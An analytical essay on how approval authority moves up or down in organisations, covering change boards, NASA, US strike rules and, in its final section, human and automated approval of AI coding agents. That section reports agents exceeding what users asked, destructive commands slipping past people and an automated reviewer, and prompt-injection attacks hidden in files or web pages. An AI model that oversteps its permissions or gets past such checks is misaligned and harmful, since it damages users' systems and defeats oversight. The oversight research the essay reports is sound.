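Software teams face the same choice whenever they change a system that customers are using. Many companies require important changes to be approved by a change advisory board, a group from outside the team. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), an annual survey of software professionals, respondents whose changes needed approval from a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely as other respondents to be in the lowest performance group. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) had also found that outside approval greatly slowed delivery, with a "negligible effect" on failures.

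One reason to be careful with these survey correlations is that companies may create boards because their changes keep failing. Suppose one company has fragile systems, and 30 percent of its changes would fail without a board but only 15 percent fail with one. Another company has sturdier systems, no board, and a 15 percent failure rate. A survey of the two would find no link between boards and failure rates, even though the board halved the first company's failures.

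The figure of 2.6 is also less surprising than it looks, because DORA's measure of performance includes how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. A board that meets every two weeks will make releases less frequent and delay changes. The finding about failures doesn't have this problem, but the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice in the 2014 survey, so it provides little evidence about boards.

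Boards at financial firms approved more than 90 percent of the major changes in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's 2019 data, and some hadn't rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so the boards did have risky proposals to consider. The regulator suggested that the boards might be acting as "flight control", as Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports. Such a board can be useful because it keeps changes from colliding, but it doesn't judge whether each one is safe, as most people would expect an approval board to do.

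However, the same review also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had more successful changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow. That is a correlation too, and better-run firms may simply have older arrangements. Forrester's *The New Change Management* may help reconcile the findings. In its survey, effective change management was associated with more reliable systems, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not. Boards may help with the difficult changes and waste their time on the rest.

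DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends something close to this. A colleague reviews each change, automated tests catch common errors, and high-risk changes get additional scrutiny. Senior people decide questions such as whether to release a product early at greater risk. Day-to-day approval moves down to peers, but scrutiny may well increase, because a colleague who knows the code can find mistakes that a distant board would miss.

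### When a senior approver adds something

A senior approver can improve a decision if she knows something the requester doesn't. The finance director at the manufacturer may know that three other departments are about to sign contracts with the same failing supplier. A change board may notice that two teams plan to alter connected systems on the same weekend. Each request looks fine on its own, so a more careful department head or programmer wouldn't have found the problem. The monitors in Punjab probably had no such knowledge when an officer was buying paper.

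An outside approver can also help because her interests differ from those of the people doing the work. If an official is steering a contract to a friend, his greater knowledge of the project makes the problem worse, while an outsider who understands less of it may still ask why an anonymous firm won. This is the best argument for keeping some approvals away from the people who do the work, even when they are the experts.

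Special knowledge and independence don't help if the approver doesn't review the case. Cigna's doctors had the right training, and the main difference between them and the independent doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial was that the independent doctor had read his record. At Wells Fargo the signer had no special knowledge, independence or time, so her signature only added a step to the process.

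The size of the decision also matters. If the full federal procedure costs $12,800, it has to improve a $150,000 contract by 8.5 percent to pay for itself. For a $15 million contract, an improvement of less than a tenth of one percent would be enough. Even if the procedure cost ten times as much for the larger contract, an improvement of less than one percent would cover it.

A company can find out more by recording what its approvers change. A finance director who never refuses a payment but sends one in twenty back with a corrected price is clearly adding something. If a year of her reviews changes nothing, she is probably only adding delay, unless department heads are more careful because they know she will review their payments.

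The studies that favour approval at lower levels all concern frequent decisions with modest stakes. The officers in Punjab bought office supplies, Carril's main results come from contracts worth $50,000 to $300,000, and a software team can often reverse a bad change within hours. These studies are good evidence for letting the manufacturer's department heads approve the 99 ordinary payments, but none measured how often a junior approver would miss the one that could cost $5 million.

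## Does authority ever move back up?

Approval authority can move up as well as down. For example, the non-combatant values reported for American campaigns fell between 2007 and 2014 before rising again. But three theories that grew out of accident research suggest that looser practice tends to last.

### Why looser practice tends to stay

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space with three edges. Past one edge the organisation goes broke, past another the staff are overworked, and past the last accidents happen. People always have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers reward the variations that save money and workers prefer the ones that save effort, and both pressures push work towards the accident edge.

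Suppose staff at the imaginary manufacturer try ten small changes a year to how they approve payments, five that save time and five that add care. If they keep four of the time-saving changes and one of the careful ones, approval loosens by a net three steps a year, although nobody decided to loosen it. A safety campaign might persuade them to keep four of the careful changes as well, which would stop the drift. When the campaign ends, the drift resumes at the same rate. Rasmussen likewise thinks that such campaigns work only while the pressure continues.

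Extra layers of protection can hide the drift. If one person skips a check, the other checks still catch most errors, so nobody sees a problem and the person keeps skipping it. Rasmussen's examples include the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Staff in separate departments had allowed too many passengers, accepted overloaded trucks and pressed the crew for time, and none of them could see how their choices combined.

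All of this evidence comes from disasters, so it can't show how many organisations faced the same pressure and stayed well within safe limits. A firm that did so for decades would count against the theory, and so would an office where everyday practice became stricter than the written rule.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Her explanation, the "normalization of deviance", does not depend on anyone having done so.

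It starts when a part behaves in a way its designers didn't expect. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers examined the damage and judged it acceptable, the shuttle came home safely, and that judgement became a precedent for the next one. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how easy the later warnings were to misread. When a flight with damage was followed by one without, it suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage looked like a freak event, and damage that kept recurring came to look normal. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss.

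Senior people reviewed every launch in four stages, but they relied on analysis from the project teams they were reviewing, so each stage tended to confirm the judgement of the one below. The final approver's rank stayed the same as the amount of damage he was approving grew.

Vaughan's account would be hard to defend if safe flights had often failed to reassure people and NASA had regularly stopped to investigate faults that had done no harm. NASA did halt flights to repair a cracked fuel duct, but Vaughan regards that as a clear threat, unlike the ambiguous problems the agency learned to accept. This is plausible, though a fault is much easier to classify as clear or ambiguous once its consequences are known.

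The third theory comes from a case of friendly fire. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Scott Snook, an Army officer, attributes the accident to "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

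In Snook's account, planners write rules for a day when every unit depends closely on the others. Most days aren't like that, so each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work. In northern Iraq, orders said fighters would sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters had been going in first for a long time without trouble. Then one morning the units suddenly did depend on each other, and each assumed the others were following the original orders. The fighter pilots believed they were the first in the zone, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and shot them down.

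If Snook is right, units that work together every day should drift less, because they notice each other's departures from the rules. Finding just as much drift among them would count against his theory. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* treats the same shootdown as a failure of control at every level of the organisation. On that view, drift continues because commanders have no good way to find out that practice has changed, not because it is a natural force.

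### What happened to NASA's reforms

The Challenger accident led NASA to move control of the shuttle programme up from Houston to its headquarters in Washington. NASA also let engineers attend every stage of the launch review and had astronauts sign the final authorisation.

Part of the reform was weak from the start. A presidential commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all safety work. According to Vaughan, NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety staff, funded by the programmes they were checking. Other improvements were gradually lost as budgets shrank and the agency again cut safety staff and handed more of their work to contractors. Each safe landing made the cuts look reasonable. Foam had been breaking off shuttle fuel tanks for years before 2003, when a piece damaged Columbia's wing during launch and the shuttle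 broke up on its way home.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for another round of changes and warned that they "will be internally resisted".

The first reforms did not clearly fail. Vaughan points out that an accident draws attention to everything the reforms didn't fix, while the mistakes they prevented remain unknown. Between the two disasters, 87 missions came back safely. The change from one loss in 25 flights to one in 88 could reflect a large improvement or luck.

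### Four sets of rules for strikes outside war zones

According to a leaked military study, a US drone strike in Yemen or Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and a single objection would stop it. CBS News summarises the study in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

President Obama put a similar system in writing in May 2013. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes and raids outside "areas of active hostilities" (roughly, places where the United States was not openly at war). It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt, according to PBS's *U.S. discloses more conditions for lethal drone strikes* (2016). WFSU's *U.S. Releases Procedures for Approving Strikes Against Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that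 many senior officials took part in each decision. The aim, according to a White House fact sheet, was to "formalize and strengthen" the existing review, so the guidance mostly fixed approval at a level that was already high. The trigger was a policy choice, made while public criticism of drone strikes was growing.

President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. The new rules let commanders in the field decide on attacks that fitted broad "operating principles", according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. The principles still called for near certainty that civilians would be safe, with flexible exceptions, but commanders now applied that standard.

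President Biden suspended those rules after taking office and approved a stricter replacement in 2022. The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) describes the replacement as the product of an extensive review across government. A senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were "carbon copies" of those from Obama's second term.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that loosened the rules again. Commanders could now strike without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025). Hegseth confirmed the news by posting "Correct." It was unclear at the time whether other regional commands had received the same directive.

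A defence official told Riley Ceder of Military Times that White House involvement under Biden had slowed strikes on targets that might soon move. This is the usual argument for delegating, and it may well have been fair. Wes Bryant, the former strike controller, told the Washington Post that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints". He thought such chokepoints made sense only when an operation had major geopolitical implications (Lamothe, *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*). But the delays existed under Biden too, and the rule changed about three weeks after a new president took office. The White House also presented the change in party terms when a spokesman told Lamothe that it would not tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy".

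The new rules let commanders strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Trump had ordered that designation for drug cartels on his first day back in office. According to Ceder's source, the combination let military leaders fire on cartels with fewer approvals. Other checks were weakening at the same time. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

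Throughout the Biden years, defensive strikes typically still needed only the regional command's approval. When Washington tightens its control over planned strikes, the defensive category becomes more attractive to an impatient commander.

### Afghanistan in 2009

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009, about a month after American air strikes killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai. In July he issued a tactical directive that sharply restricted air strikes on houses, with an exception for self-defence. Both the Granai strikes and a new strategy prompted the directive. McChrystal believed that the war depended on the support of Afghan civilians and that bombing their homes was losing that support.

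The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths fell even though the number of foreign troops was growing quickly. These figures don't isolate the directive's effect, because the strategy, the tactics and the places where troops fought were also changing.

The self-defence exception caused trouble within two months. Near Kunduz in September 2009, a German colonel asked American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. To get the aircraft, he reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were near the tankers. The bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. The directive had made ordinary strikes harder to approve, but commanders were still under pressure to strike, and the quickest way around the directive was to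 classify a strike as self-defence.

Elsewhere, officers went further than the directive required. When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he issued a revised version that barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Some troops had complained that they couldn't get air support they were entitled to. This counts against the simplest version of Rasmussen's account, because everyday practice had become stricter than the rule. It makes sense if an officer expects more blame for a dead family than for a refused strike. Cost and effort are only two of the pressures on people, and fear of blame can make them stricter.

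Control over air power loosened again during Trump's first term, and Lamothe reports a significant rise in air strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and elsewhere.

| Change | Direction | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan directive, 2009 | Up | Civilian deaths and a new strategy |
| Revised Afghanistan directive, 2010 | Slightly down | New commander, complaints from troops |
| Guidance for strikes outside war zones, 2013 | Up slightly | Presidential policy |
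| Replacement rules, 2017 | Down | Election |
| Suspension in 2021, new memorandum in 2022 | Up | Election |
| Directive of February 2025 | Down | Election, with slow approval as the stated reason |

### When technology pulls decisions upward

From 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers personally chose many of the targets for the bombing of North Vietnam, often over lunch on Tuesdays. Johnson feared that the wrong target could bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. He could hardly have managed the air campaign this way without fast, reliable communications with the Pacific.

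Even so, President Johnson controlled only part of the bombing. The White House picked fixed targets such as bridges and fuel depots. Pilots chose many moving targets, such as trucks, within limits Washington set. Commanders in the region ran most of the air war in South Vietnam. In 1972 President Nixon gave his commanders much more freedom over targets in the North.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) give a similar example in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because consulting their governments took too long, but today they rarely make major decisions. Nurses, however, have gained authority because computers help them diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. Bloom and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing technology that makes it easier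 to ask someone else from technology that makes it easier to find out for yourself.

Their theory extends Garicano's model, in which workers deal with common problems and pass the exceptions up. A worker should keep learning to handle rarer problems until

cost of learning one more type of problem = how often it comes up × cost of asking about it

Suppose the types of problem at a plant range from common to rare, with frequency falling steadily to zero. A manager who has learned to handle the most common 80 percent of types can resolve 96 percent of cases, and she sends the other 4 percent to headquarters. If asking headquarters took half the effort, she would do best to learn only 60 percent of the types and send up 16 percent of cases. If learning took half the effort instead, she would do best to learn 90 percent of the types and send up 1 percent.

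To test this, Bloom and colleagues combined software records with interviews of plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. Managers had more autonomy where the firm used planning software that brings together its data on orders, stock and staff. They had less where it used an internal network linking its sites. Each difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, so managers at a firm with both technologies would have about as much autonomy as managers at a firm with neither.

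The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the result. Firms with one technology tended to have the other, so a hidden trait such as good management would probably push both figures in the same direction. The researchers also used firms' distance from the German town where the leading planning-software company has its headquarters, because nearby firms tended to adopt such software earlier. This check supported a causal effect of the software on autonomy. The network result is less certain, and the effect of networks was too small to distinguish from zero for factory workers, though not for plant managers. The data also come from the mid-2000s and cover ordinary business decisions, not the approval of dangerous actions.

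By this logic, live drone video that reaches a general's desk should pull strike decisions upward, and targeting software in a colonel's operations room should push them down. But a video link only makes it easier to ask the general. It doesn't add hours to the general's day, so each question becomes harder to fit in as the questions multiply. Johnson could choose targets over a weekly lunch because there weren't many on the list, and he couldn't have chosen a thousand in a day.

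### Drift, cycle or political choice

Three of the six changes to written rules in the table moved authority up, whereas steady downward drift would make upward moves rare and small. Everyday practice fits the theory better. NASA accepted more and more damage without changing who approved a launch, and the helicopters in Iraq flew ahead of the fighters while the orders stayed the same. Petraeus's officers, who were stricter than required, are an exception.

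Practice may loosen in quiet times until a disaster forces a correction, but disasters don't reliably produce one. NASA went through this cycle twice, the Afghanistan directive followed the deaths at Granai, and Central Command tightened its checks on planned targets after the school strike in Minab. However, the Mosul explosion of March 2017 led to no announced return of strike approval to higher ranks, and the deaths at Karama couldn't prompt one because Central Command denied the strike. For a correction to happen, someone with the power to tighten the rules has to learn of the harm, accept responsibility for it and consider it worse than slower operations.

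Shifts in the rules for strikes outside war zones look much more like political choice than drift. Each of the three changes of president since 2017 reversed the direction of policy, without a new disaster to prompt it. Calling the 2025 directive "drift" would hide that identifiable people chose it, defended it and could undo it.

These explanations can all be true of one organisation because some concern its written rules and others its practice. An election can move authority up or down in the written rules in a day. Practice depends on workload, habit and blame, which a new rule doesn't change by itself. When a president takes decisions back to Washington, commanders still want the same number of strikes, so the queue gets longer and people have more reason to find an emergency category or sign faster. An upward move is therefore more likely to last if it comes with more reviewers or fewer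 requests. NASA's upward move came with extra money and staff at first, and gradually weakened as both disappeared.

### Quiet tightening

Most of what is known about approval comes from investigations of things that went wrong, which are a biased sample. Suppose 500 offices move approval authority down and 500 move it up. If one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second end up in a public scandal, newspapers will report 50 cases of authority moving down and five of it moving up. A reader would conclude that authority moves down ten times as often as it moves up, even though both are equally common.

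Overly strict approval does harm too, but the harm is harder to notice. Nobody can name the people, if any, who died because American planners spared the Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa. Over 25 years, inflation tightened the US government's limit for small purchases without causing any scandal.

Governments can bias the record in the opposite direction by publicizing their restraint. The Obama administration immediately published a summary of its 2013 guidance, which tightened the rules, but released the full text only after a court order. The Trump administration loosened the rules in 2017 and refused to acknowledge that the new ones existed until a federal court ruled against it in 2020, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that had sued. For several years, anyone relying on official announcements would have known only about the tightening.

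The purchasing limits avoid both problems because the government publishes every change, whether or not anything went wrong. A comparable record of military strikes would list the approver, category and time taken for each strike over twenty years. Researchers could then see whether authority moved down between elections as well as after them, and whether self-defence strikes became more common each time Washington tightened control.

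## What do people do when AI agents ask for approval?

An AI agent's software can log every permission prompt and answer, so vendors have the kind of complete record that is missing for military strikes. Anthropic published parts of its record for Claude Code in February, March and August 2026. In August it also published an experiment with planted requests, which can measure what people miss, as the planted mammograms did for radiologists.

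### From approving to watching

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that users who had run fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of this rise is probably people finding the setting they had wanted from the start. Another part could come from which users stay with the agent. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always skip approval and 80 never do. If all 20 but only 30 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share who skip approval rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits.

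Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference in the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

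Either reading depends on how many actions a turn contains. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions, interrupting 5 percent of turns means one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user's turn contains 20 actions, interrupting 9 percent of turns means one per 222. Interruptions per action would then have fallen slightly, even though the published rate per turn nearly doubled.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, the largest group (32 percent) supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 percent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34 percent when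 it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So interruptions do prevent some harm, but only if someone is watching at the right moment, and they can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. Only 0.8 percent of agent actions appeared to be irreversible on Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

The API data also showed less human involvement in harder tasks. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Approval by rank is meant to increase human involvement as tasks get harder. Anthropic says the drop occurs because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, which is the volume problem again. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

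Better performance may also justify some of this freedom. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What the approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

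A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are rubber-stamping prompts. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.5 percent, while users who approve 97 percent refuse 30. Anthropic built an automated reviewer to replace the prompts, and in a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Judged by approval rate alone, it would seem less careful than the people it replaced.

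Users reject plans far more often, 39 percent of the time, but rejecting a plan is also how they ask for changes, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a second draft. Prompts also give people less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format.

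### One dangerous command in each session

The August experiment avoids the problem of not knowing which requests should have been refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved.

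The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The company published these totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
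| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands the reviewer caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Adding a person who clicks through prompts would therefore have caught few of the commands the reviewer missed.

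Testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster from the start.

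Fatigue explains less of the failure than the drop suggests. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. If they had kept catching 17 percent throughout, they would have caught about 36 more of the 1,053. People also tend to miss a danger that appears once among dozens of routine requests, even when they are fresh, and many testers may not have understood the command.

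### Would people do better with something to lose?

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the testers had nothing to protect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approves a destructive command on a disposable machine may be judging the risk to that machine sensibly.

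Higher stakes would have to make a very large difference to reverse the result, though. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54 percent, still well below 89 percent.

The 89 percent figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only nine, each shown equally often, a reviewer that always missed one would also score 89 percent. Its catch rate across the full range of dangerous commands could then be much higher or lower. The human figure has the same problem, since a few very obscure commands would make people look worse at this than they are.

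People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached.

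This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Unwanted actions made up 39 percent of Yan's 18 requests, compared with one in a whole session in Anthropic's study. Each of Yan's prompts also described the action in plain language, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. The unwanted actions varied in severity. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Together, the two studies suggest that people can judge an agent's requests fairly well when there are few of them, they are easy to understand and a good share deserve refusal, none of which is true of a long coding session.

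Yan also tested two alternatives, one of which had an AI model review the actions first and pass the doubtful ones to the participant. The model passed along all seven unwanted actions, but participants blocked only 54 percent of them. In Anthropic's system, the reviewer usually blocks the action itself, so its accuracy directly affects how many unwanted actions are stopped.

In the other alternative, participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything (about 11 instead of 18) but blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people stricter, possibly because writing the rules made them feel protected, though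 the study can't confirm this. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone after the random assignment had ended.

### What developers report about themselves

Developers report being more careful than the experiment suggests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading the requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

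About 77 percent of respondents also said they pay closer attention when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Yet 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which closer attention should have caught. The testers probably cared less because nothing was at stake, and people probably say they are more careful than they are.

Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the finished code doesn't protect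 against an action that leaves no trace in it, such as deleting a folder somewhere else.

Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and also approve more. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

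These are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions and rejected most of the others because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

### Approving in advance

Many people stop the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

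Some of these permissions are narrow, such as allowing one test program to run, but many let the agent run almost anything. Anthropic gives figures of 5 percent for rules that allow every shell command and 43 percent for rules that are practically equivalent, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. Almost half of all users had approved nearly everything in advance if the figures cover all users, and about a quarter had if they cover only users with rules.

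A standing permission is a formal delegation, like those in companies and armies, except that the user delegates to the same agent whose actions the prompt was supposed to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do.

Standing permissions also make the approval rate harder to interpret because the 97 percent figure, like the finance director's file, leaves out every action that never came up for approval. If users exempt safe commands, the approval rate should fall because the remaining prompts should be riskier. It should also fall if the users who would approve anything turn prompts off, since the remaining users should be more careful. But the reported rate rose between March and August. Better agents, more reflexive clicking, or a change in who was using the product could explain the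 rise.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28 percent. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't make the effect on their files clear. The 28 percent is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different populations, but it gives no reason to think that the prompts were preventing much of this damage.

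### The change of default

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which moves approval to an automated reviewer. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a research preview, and within months auto mode had become the normal way to start a session.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Research preview for teams |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users |
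| August 14 | Default for new Claude Code sessions on paid individual and team plans |
| Late October | Rollout begins as the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By mid-November | Default for new Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan |

The last row covers business customers. In August, large companies and customers who reached Claude through a cloud provider still had to opt in to auto mode, and Anthropic said it planned to change that in the coming month. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting setting on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. Soldani (2026) checked the product for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* up to November 12, when the current version was 2.1.322.

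There are exceptions. A company's administrators can turn auto mode off, and a user's saved setting normally stays in place. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Automated scripts with nobody present also start that way, and the software refuses any action that would need approval unless someone has arranged the approval in advance.

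In the military and office cases, the organisation or its government chose to move approval to a lower level. Here the supplier made that choice, and the new arrangement applied to any customer who did nothing. Anthropic promised to notify large companies' administrators beforehand, but an administrator who overlooks the notice delegates approval without deciding to.

Auto mode's effect on scrutiny depends on how a user handled approvals before. It sets aside standing permissions that would let the agent run any code, so the commands they covered now go to the automated reviewer. The new default adds a check for developers who had already exempted everything from approval, but Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for those who read each prompt.

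### How good is the automated reviewer?

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. A quick filter checks each action first, and a slower step reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The second step greatly reduces false alarms but lets a few additional dangerous actions through.

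In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted. It missed 17 percent, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project may not realise how much deletion the agent takes that request to allow. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

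Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than its experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own settings, perhaps for different kinds of work, and Anthropic didn't report what share of sessions in each mode was flagged. If the system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 100,000, so auto mode would be no safer.

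The company also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more finished code changes. But it published the 17 percent miss rate itself, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against its current models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation,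 because he doubts that any reviewer could recognise every harmful step that looks like part of a project's normal instructions. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that it can't do much harm if it is deceived.

In any case, the test by Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about the automated reviewer, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly all of the attacks themselves and the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. With all approval turned off, the same attacks succeeded against these models only 0.09 percent of the time on average.

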